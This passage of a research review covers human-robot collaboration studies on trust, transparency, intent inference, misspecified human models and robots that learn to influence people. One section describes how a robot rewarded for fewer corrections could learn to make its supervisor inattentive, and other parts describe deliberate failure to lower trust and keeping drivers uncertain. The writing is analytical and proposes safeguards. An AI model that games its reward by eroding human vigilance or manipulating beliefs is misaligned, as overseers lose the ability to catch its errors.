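In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot had to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. People could intervene whenever it reached for an object. The robot's clearing an object earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, but an object earned nothing if the person intervened. Dropping the can would lose 4 points, and dropping the glass would lose 9.

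The researchers fitted a model of trust to data from 222 people online. They then compared a trust-aware policy with a baseline that ignored trust, using 201 other people who watched videos and 20 who worked with a real robot. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last, while the baseline robot began with the glass because it was worth the most. The trust-aware robot earned significantly more reward both online (p = 0.006) and in person (p = 0.004). When the real robot used the trust-aware policy, people never intervened on the can, and they intervened on the glass 71 percent less often than under the baseline.

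This is good evidence that the order matters, but weaker evidence that tracking each person's trust helps, because a robot that always followed the order "bottles, can, glass" might have done as well. The robot never failed in these tests, so there was little reason to treat people differently. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The fitted models support the same conclusion. The model with trust had a log-likelihood of −153.37, compared with −156.40 for the model without it, a gain of about 3. The trust model has three more parameters, and with about 1,110 choices, the Bayesian information criterion would require a gain of about 10 to justify them. This comparison is rough because the researchers used a different fitting method.

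Tracking trust could matter more when the robot is unreliable. The researchers computed a policy for a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. Under this policy, the robot first reaches for the can to see whether the person intervenes. If they don't, it deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will trust it less and take the glass themselves. The researchers did not test this policy on people.

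### Changing how much the machine explains

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and colleagues varied how much information a robot gave people when it scouted buildings for gunmen. Participants searched 15 buildings per mission and chose light or heavy armour for each one. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting a gunman in light armour added 20 seconds. The robot's advice was right 70 percent of the time. At low transparency, the robot gave only its report and advice. At medium transparency, it added a bar showing the level of danger, and at high transparency it also showed seven thermal images.

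Trusting the robot more could slow people down in this task. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30 percent chance of gunmen, so following the advice took 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average. Wearing heavy armour every time took 7 seconds. People could beat 7 seconds only by judging when the robot was wrong, and the thermal images helped them do so.

The researchers fitted their model to data from 196 people, using agreement with the robot to infer trust and response time to infer workload. In the fitted model, people disagree with probability 0.997 in the low-trust state and agree with probability 0.979 in the high-trust state, so the trust state is nearly equivalent to the person's latest answer. Starting from even odds, a single agreement raises the belief in high trust to 99.7 percent. The model can still predict whether someone will agree next time, but a table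 of how often people switch between agreeing and disagreeing would contain nearly the same information.

Workload is less closely tied to a single response. Response times average 0.7 seconds in the low-workload state and 3.0 seconds in the high-workload state, and the two distributions overlap. A slow answer can also mean that the person was looking elsewhere, so the state could equally reflect attention.

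The robot used the QMDP method to choose its level of transparency, with a reward for both good decisions and fast responses. The researchers tested three weightings of the two goals on 100 people in one study and 97 in another. With all three adaptive policies, people made better decisions than with fixed low transparency and answered faster than with fixed high transparency, but they did not match the decision quality of fixed high transparency or the speed of fixed low transparency.

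The researchers fairly describe this as a way for engineers to set the trade-off between accuracy and speed. However, showing the thermal images in a random half of trials would probably also give results between the two extremes. The studies did not test whether the adaptive policy outperformed random switching, which it would have to do to show that the estimates of trust and workload were useful. The adaptive policies may also have been at a disadvantage, because the model was fitted to missions in which transparency stayed fixed and so could not account for any effect of changing transparency between buildings.

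### Coaching teams whose intents diverge

The experiments closest to this report's main subject use inferred intent to coach a team. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) introduced TIC, a program that watches teammates who cannot talk and who see only part of the scene. TIC uses a BTIL model to infer what each teammate intends to do next and steps in when their plans conflict.

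TIC estimates the reward g that the team can expect in situation s with its current intents x̂, and the reward it could expect with the best combination x*. It recommends x* if

g(x* | s) − g(x̂ | s) > c + δ

where c is the penalty for interrupting the team and δ is an extra margin that prevents interruptions for small gains. In tests with simulated teams, TIC inferred intents with over 80 percent accuracy in two tasks and about 60 percent in two others. It improved performance in all four when the margin was well chosen, so a coach can be useful even if it is often wrong about what people intend.

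In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to build a coach for people. They fitted the human model to 40 people who worked with a robot teammate, using 30 percent of the intent labels that participants had provided. They then ran an experiment with 60 other people, half of whom had the coach, also called Socratic. In one task, the person and the robot had to carry three heavy boxes together. In the other, they rescued up to seven flood victims, sometimes separately and sometimes by repairing a bridge together.

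| | With Socratic | Without a coach | Interventions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (150 minus time steps and interventions) | 90.8 | 78.6 | 3.9 |
| Flood (victims rescued) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Both differences were statistically significant. With the penalty for interventions added back, the coached teams took about 55 time steps to move the boxes, compared with 71 for the others. In the box task, Socratic intervened only when the predicted saving was more than six steps, so it didn't need to detect every small disagreement.

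This is the strongest result with people for a policy based on inferred intent, but the control group had no coach. Socratic could see the whole scene, while the person could see only the area near them, so any sensible instruction from it might help, even without inferring intent. In the box task, the order of the boxes doesn't matter as long as both teammates choose the same one, so a coach that announced an order at the start could have prevented many of the conflicts. A second control group with this kind of coach would show how much inferring intent added.

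### Nudging people towards a skill

*Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) compared two adaptive systems. Participants wore a hand exoskeleton that measured 20 joint movements and converted them into cursor movements. They had to discover how to move their fingers to reach targets on a screen. The system could vibrate one fingertip before or early in each reach to suggest moving that finger more.

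The researchers used an input-output HMM with seven hidden levels of skill and computed a policy with QMDP. One group of ten people received vibrations chosen by this policy, a second received none, and a third received vibrations chosen by a heuristic. The heuristic compared the hand's current posture with one that would put the cursor on the target and favoured the finger that needed the smallest adjustment, so it adapted to each movement without estimating skill.

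The skill-based group ended its reaches closer to the targets than the heuristic group did (p = 0.025). The evidence for a difference from the group without vibrations was weaker (p = 0.064), though the researchers count it as significant because they set the threshold at 0.10. The skill-based group's paths were also straighter on average, but not significantly. Of the paper's 20 comparisons of accuracy and straightness, only the first one described here has a p-value below 0.05.

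The skill-based group reached "mastery" after a median of 150 trials, significantly sooner than either of the other groups. Mastery here means that the model's estimate of a person's skill has passed a threshold. The policy was designed to move people into the states that the model classes as skilled, so the measure favours that policy. In addition, the model was fitted to data from only five people, all members of the heuristic group, who were also included in the comparison.

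### The value of inference by itself

A cleaner design keeps the policy the same and changes only the information it has about the person. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated people. A person and an agent shared the task of visiting nine places in a maze, earning 100 points per place and losing 2 per step. The table gives the average reward for four policies when the agent was given the person's true intent, inferred it from their movements, or had no information about it.

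| Policy | True intent | Inferred intent | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the whole belief | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 |
| Most probable best action | 768.98 | 768.54 | 763.38 |
| Acts on the most probable intent | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 |
| Weights intents by the belief, like QMDP | 769.21 | 764.52 | 754.79 |

Inferring intent added 9.7 points for the QMDP-like policy but only 1.8 for the policy trained on the whole belief, less than the penalty for a single step. Even with no information about intent, the policy trained on the whole belief beat all the others with perfect information. Most of its advantage therefore came from better planning, because it had learned to act well under any degree of uncertainty.

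The benefit of inferring intent in this table depends on the task as well as the policy. If the agent and the person head for the same place, they waste a few steps and can then move on to the next place. Taking a parcel to the wrong shelf may be much harder to correct. The simulated people also behaved as the agent's model assumed, which would make their intent easier to infer than real people's.

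A pilot study found a similar pattern in people's trust. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) compares a language-model agent that infers the person's goal with a version without goal inference and with a policy trained in advance by reinforcement learning. Their average trust scores were 84.9, 81.1 and 57.1 respectively. Adding goal inference raised the score by 3.8 points, while both language-model agents scored at least 24 points higher than the reinforcement-learning policy. These scores measure people's feelings about the agents, and trust can rise without any improvement in task performance.

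Learning a policy from data about the person doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compares a learned agent that uses physiological data with a rule-based agent in a multitasking test. The learned agent was rated higher for trust (3.54 against 3.04) and lower for workload (2.38 against 2.71). But a second learned agent was rated 2.99 for workload, worse than the rule-based agent. The researchers suggest that the physiological data explain the first agent's higher trust rating. Testing this would require running the same agent without those data.

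### The people left out

The two main trust studies also excluded some of the people who would matter most for a model of attention. Mangalindan and colleagues dropped six of their first 39 students for reasons such as constantly checking their phones, and two of the 20 in the second experiment for similar reasons. Akash and colleagues dropped anyone who took longer than about 40 seconds over any of their 45 decisions. This removed 25 of their first 221 participants because of roughly 50 slow responses out of nearly 10,000.

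These exclusions make sense in a study of trust, because a student looking at a phone will let the robot try whether they trust it or not, and the fitted model would count this as evidence of trust. But a deployed robot can't remove such people from its log. The published gains apply to supervisors whom an experimenter had already judged attentive, and a test of attention tracking would need to include inattentive supervisors too.

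## What goes wrong when the human model is mistaken or people adapt to the agent?

A deployed robot will meet people its human model doesn't describe. Some will want something the designer never listed, and others will misunderstand what the robot can do. People also change how they behave as they get used to a robot, and a robot that plans with a model of the person may learn to influence their behavior on purpose.

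### Confidence in the wrong goal

Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor wants the parcel on a packing table, but the model includes only shelves A and B. The filtering update still makes the probabilities of A and B add up to one. A steer that has probability 0.02 under A and 0.01 under B is unlikely under both, but it doubles the odds in favour of A. After ten such steers, a robot that started with even odds assigns A a probability of 99.9 percent. Allowing a 5 percent chance that the supervisor changes their mind at each step only lowers this to about 95 percent.

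Ten such steers in a row are very improbable under both goals, which is evidence that neither fits. Normalising the belief discards that evidence. One remedy is to add a third state, "something else", in which this kind of steer has probability 0.1. Even if this state starts at 5 percent, with A and B sharing the rest equally, it reaches 68 percent after two steers.

A longer list of goals doesn't help when the person is mistaken about the robot. A supervisor who thinks the robot turns faster than it does may steer towards shelf A too late, then make corrections that look like those of someone who wants B. The model may then infer B, even though A is on its list, because it assumes that the supervisor knows how the robot moves.

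### How modelling errors affect inferred rewards

No human model will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in what the agent infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for rewards inferred from demonstrations. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the assumed and true probabilities of a person's actions match and grows as they differ.

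Hong and colleagues first show that, when actions are continuous, the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half its largest possible value even if the person's true behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation. Their proof constructs a person who differs from the model only in a tiny range around each recorded action. They think such a person is unlikely to exist.

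Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that probabilities change smoothly with the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) · D

where D is the average divergence in the situations the person visits and c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. Because the error is squared, cutting D to a quarter only halves the guaranteed distance from the true reward. The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it does.

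The guarantee can also be very loose. For a person with false beliefs about how actions change the world, D is provably at most 2|A|R ÷ (1 − γ)² times the size of the largest error in those beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward and γ the discount factor. With three actions, rewards of up to 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a belief error of 0.01, this limit is 24. For comparison, the divergence between the watching and distracted supervisors in the earlier worked update is about 1.1. The theorem therefore shows that better models eventually give better rewards, but not that a given model is good enough.

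The experiments were more encouraging. When simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the human model. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were competent could infer the wrong position for the pad. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into the assumed model.

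Mixing in the true behaviour is an easy way to improve the model, because it corrects every mistake at once. A modeller who fixes one bias but leaves another may not see the same steady improvement. The analysis also assumes that correct modelling would identify the reward, which sets aside the difficulty of separating what people want from how well they pursue it.

### When a wrong model gives good results

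*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of human model in a driving task where all the drivers were simulated. The "theory of mind" model assumed that the driver was maximizing a reward for things such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and learned only the weights. The black-box model was a neural network that predicted the driver's movements without assuming any purpose. The robot car had trucks ahead of it and did best by merging in front of the other driver, who would then slow down.

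The researchers then had drivers depart from the theory in eight ways. Some drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or panicked when a car came close behind. One wanted to stay in front of the robot car. The theory-based car still did well, and the black box never did better, even with more data.

Part of this success was luck. The theory predicted that the driver who wanted to stay in front would slow down more than they did. Merging was worthwhile over the whole drive, but the robot car planned only a few steps ahead and would have waited if its prediction had been better. Swamy and colleagues warn that in another task the false prediction and the short-sighted planning could add up instead of cancelling out. They had dropped an earlier version of the task, in which the robot approached from behind, because almost any prediction led to the right plan. High reward is therefore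 weak evidence that a human model is correct.

### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

Confidence-aware prediction lets a robot notice that its model is failing while it is in use. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from the usual assumption that people favour actions with a high long-run reward Q:

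P(u | x) ∝ exp[β · Q(x, u)]

Most researchers treat β as a fixed measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, and as a hidden state in an HMM. The robot keeps a probability distribution over about ten values of β and updates it each time the person moves. Between updates, it flattens the distribution slightly so that older movements count less.

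Suppose a person can step towards the expected goal (Q = 0), sideways (−1) or away (−2), and that β is either 0 or 3. The three steps have probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002 if β = 3, and one third each if β = 0. The robot starts with even odds on the two values of β and, for simplicity, weights old and new evidence equally.

| Observed so far | Belief in β = 3 | Predicted chance that the next step is towards the goal |
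|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards the goal | 96% | 92% |
| Then one step sideways | 77% | 81% |
| Then another step sideways | 32% | 53% |

After two unexpected steps, the robot's prediction covers many more places where the person might go, so it leaves more room.

The researchers tested this by replaying 48 recorded walks by 16 people around a simulated drone, so the people could not react to it. When people walked straight to a known goal, inferring β made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the drone with inferred β generally kept further away than drones with a fixed high or low β, and arrived sooner. When they walked to a goal missing from the model, the drone with inferred β kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster.

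*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) infers β and the goal together and makes predictions 125 times a second, fast enough for a real robot to move among several people. The paper describes the goal and β as an HMM, but the printed update has no transition step. If the robot uses it as printed and someone changes destination after walking straight for a long time, the new observations have to outweigh all the earlier evidence before the robot favors the new goal.

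Low confidence is a useful warning, but a robot can also be confident and wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. When participants kept the cup away from a laptop, which was on the robot's list of things people might care about, the robot had high confidence in the right explanation for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which were not on the list, the robot rightly had low confidence in every explanation. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was the reason.

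An agent can't tell from low confidence alone whether the person is distracted or mistaken, has changed their mind, or is pursuing an unlisted goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that tracks several possible subsets of a person's past actions and infers a change of goal when none of the subsets fits any goal it knows. The robot would make the same inference about a person who had wanted something unlisted from the start. Slowing down or asking is sensible in all these cases, unlike switching to the next goal on the list.

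### Why old logs cannot settle what a new policy will do

A human model can also fail because the robot has changed. Suppose a delivery robot chimes at every junction, and its supervisors are watching during 90 percent of its turns. The designer concludes that the supervisors hardly need the chime and removes it, and they then watch during only half of the turns.

The new robot will treat silence as stronger evidence that a turn is right than it is. Using the correction rates from the earlier feedback example and a starting belief of 50 percent that a turn is right, the old model raises that belief to 77 percent when no correction comes, but the correct figure is 62 percent. The error is also hard to notice, because inattentive supervisors make fewer corrections, so the robot appears to make fewer mistakes.

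A longer log from the old policy would not have prevented this. The likelihood of a log includes probabilities only for actions the robot took, so two models that differ only in their predictions for junctions without a chime give the old log the same probability. Any estimate for the new policy then comes from the modeller's assumptions about how one situation resembles another.

Good assumptions can help a great deal. In the driving simulation, the researchers fitted a theory-of-mind model and a black-box model to data in which the robot car drove at a constant speed near the other driver. With the theory-of-mind model, the robot predicted that a driver who avoids collisions would slow down if the robot merged in front, although the data contained no such merge. The black-box model captured only the drivers' mild reactions, and the robot using it let them pass.

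Refitting the black-box model to logs from the new robot did not correct it. The model predicted that the driver would not make room, so the robot never tried to merge. The new logs contained no merges, and the refitted model made the same prediction. The black box matched the theory only when the researchers added data from a robot that already used the best policy, and even then it needed roughly ten times as much data. No real designer has such a robot, but Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people driving around one another might serve a similar purpose.

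The designer can instead vary the robot's actions deliberately, as in the grocery-robot study, where the robot asked for help at random while the researchers collected data for the model. If the delivery robot skipped the chime at a random 5 percent of junctions, 1,000 junctions would give 50 observations without it, enough to estimate how often supervisors respond, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The designer should limit this variation to actions that are safe even if the person isn't watching.

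Even random variation shows only how people respond to an occasional missing chime. Someone who has come to rely on the chime may look up less often when it is missing than someone who has never had one, who may have developed a habit of checking. To compare a robot that chimes with one that doesn't, the designer has to give each to different people for long enough that they get used to it. The model's inputs may also need to include the robot's recent actions, not just its latest one, because people respond to what they have come to expect.

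### Robots that learn to influence people

A POMDP policy may sound a chime just to get a supervisor's attention, as in the earlier example. The same calculation will favour changing what people want or expect whenever that raises the reward.

Parekh and Losey, in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, built a system called RILI, for "Robustly Influencing Latent Intent", in which influence emerges without a separate reward for it. RILI assumes that a person has a hidden strategy z during each interaction i and changes it before the next:

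zⁱ⁺¹ = f(zⁱ, τⁱ)

Here τ is what happened in the interaction, and f is the person's rule for adapting, which varies between people and over time. A neural network learns to represent z and f from the robot's own states, actions and rewards. Reinforcement learning then finds the actions that give the highest total reward over many interactions.

The clearest example of influence is a game of tag against a simulated opponent. The opponent hid on a circle, moving clockwise if the robot had ended the previous round inside the circle and anticlockwise if it had ended outside. RILI learned to alternate between ending rounds inside and outside, which kept the opponent close to its starting place and made it easy to catch.

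Twenty-two people then played a similar game against RILI and an earlier system, LILI, which assumes that everyone adapts by the same rule. Each system played 15,000 rounds across all participants, and RILI caught people 37 percent more often. RILI started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it benefited when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often against RILI than against LILI. But each person played about 680 rounds against each system, so those last 1,000 rounds came from only about two people. In a second study, RILI matched people's choices of building blocks better than LILI did for 10 of 11 participants. The researchers had asked these participants to stick to one pattern, so the study is better evidence that RILI can predict people than that it can influence them.

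People may also learn to resist a robot's influence. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports that earlier methods influence people in the first few interactions, but people then adapt to avoid or ignore the robot.

### Keeping drivers uncertain

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a robot car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. It models two hidden variables: how strongly the driver expects the robot to give way, which changes slowly, and how the driver currently weighs progress against safety, which changes quickly. A driver who expects the robot to give way will tend to block the merge.

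The planner's influence mode keeps the driver unsure whether the robot will give way, so that the driver stays cautious. Its trust mode makes the robot predictable and accommodating. An adaptive version switches to influence mode when fewer than three of the last five merges succeeded, or when the driver seems to expect the robot to give way. All versions reject plans that are too likely to cause a collision or a failed merge.

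With simulated drivers, the influence mode held the driver's average progress to 1,534 units, compared with 1,958 in trust mode. An assertive but predictable version gave 1,963, and Mun and colleagues conclude that unpredictability preserves influence. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when the robot was predictable for several steps, so the result follows largely from that assumption.

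The better evidence comes from a driving simulator, where 30 people used a steering wheel and pedals and merged 20 times against each version. Drivers made significantly less progress against the adaptive version than against the trust version, and the difference in progress between the adaptive and influence versions was not significant (p = 0.811). On a seven-point scale, the median trust rating was 5 for the trust version, 3 for the adaptive version and 2 for the influence version. Comfort ratings were 5, 4 and 2, respectively. The adaptive version therefore recovered some of the trust the influence version lost, but people still trusted it much less than the trust version, which gave way predictably.

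The study can't confirm that drivers held the beliefs BAIT inferred. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that driving actions alone do not determine the two hidden variables. They checked the filter against labels computed with many of the same assumptions, so the two were likely to agree closely whatever the drivers were thinking.

### When fewer corrections are a bad sign

A supervisor's corrections take effort and often follow mistakes, so a designer might reward the delivery robot for needing fewer of them. But corrections can fall either because the robot makes fewer mistakes or because the supervisor is less vigilant. Suppose a watching supervisor corrects 80 percent of wrong turns, and each uncorrected wrong turn sends a parcel to the wrong shelf. The table gives the results for 100 trips.

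| | Wrong turns | Corrections | Wrong deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor always watches | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Supervisor always watches, robot makes half as many mistakes | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Supervisor watches 30 percent of the time | 10 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

The robot with an inattentive supervisor makes the most wrong deliveries of the three, yet it scores best on number of corrections because it receives the fewest. If a policy's reward rises as the supervisor's attention falls, the policy could learn by trial and error to make the supervisor inattentive, for instance by behaving perfectly on easy stretches until the supervisor stops looking. It could learn this without having a goal of deceiving anyone.

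None of the experiments with people described here shows a robot learning to do this, but simulations have produced a related effect. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) rewarded a robot arm for completing a task while changing the operator's commands as little as possible. The simulated operator wanted to put an object in one of three trays, only one of which had enough room. The robot pushed hard towards that tray until the operator's goal changed to match, and could then help less. The robot was not explicitly rewarded for changing the operator's goal. The outcome was good because the robot was right about the trays, as the researchers had assumed it would be.

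Influence can also leave people better informed. In the same paper, ten people learned to control a real robot arm that drifted to one side. When the robot exaggerated the drift early on to make it easier to notice, people's commands were significantly closer to the best ones than when they learned alone. The robot's reward included how accurately the person understood the arm, so the influence served a purpose the person would probably share. In the vigilance problem, by contrast, the supervisor trusts the robot more and relaxes, although the robot has become no more reliable.

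### Preventing harmful influence

The most direct response is to reward outcomes instead of the absence of corrections. If a scanner at each shelf checked where parcels ended up, the robot with the inattentive supervisor would score worst in the table. This works only if the designer has a record of what the supervisor wanted. If success means the parcel ends up where the supervisor wants it at the end of the trip, the robot can succeed by persuading them to prefer the nearer shelf. Recording the intended shelf before the trip prevents that, but then a sensible change of mind counts as a failure unless the supervisor can update the record.

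A designer can instead limit the robot's influence, for example by requiring that supervisors watch at least as often as they did with a robot that doesn't adapt. But the robot would enforce this limit using its own estimate of their attention, which may be wrong just when the limit matters. BAIT's hard constraint covers the merge and the risk of a collision, but doesn't limit how the robot influences the driver's beliefs. Even its trust mode is designed to make the driver believe that the robot will give way.

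Another option is to let the policy use its estimate of a person's attention but plan as if its actions couldn't change that attention. The robot would then not plan to make anyone less vigilant, but it would also never sound a chime to get their attention. A policy trained by trial and error on real people could still learn to influence their attention, because its rewards would include the effects of that influence.

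Designers can also keep the person's ability to intervene out of the robot's objective. A stop button would then work whatever the robot infers about the person's intent or attention, and pressing it would not change the robot's reward. A separate system outside the policy's control could occasionally check whether the supervisor is watching. This protects people's ability to stop the robot, but it can't make them notice when they should stop it.

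### Consent

The people in these studies agreed to take part. Participants in the RILI studies gave written consent, and a review board oversaw the BAIT study. The commuters whom Mun and colleagues mention as people a robot car might meet every day would not have agreed. The car could repeatedly draw inferences about them and influence them just because they drive to work, and they would have no practical way to refuse. A person supervising a robot can at least be told what it infers, but may have little choice if the robot is part of the job. An employer could also use the attention estimates, which are meant for steering the robot, to judge the worker.
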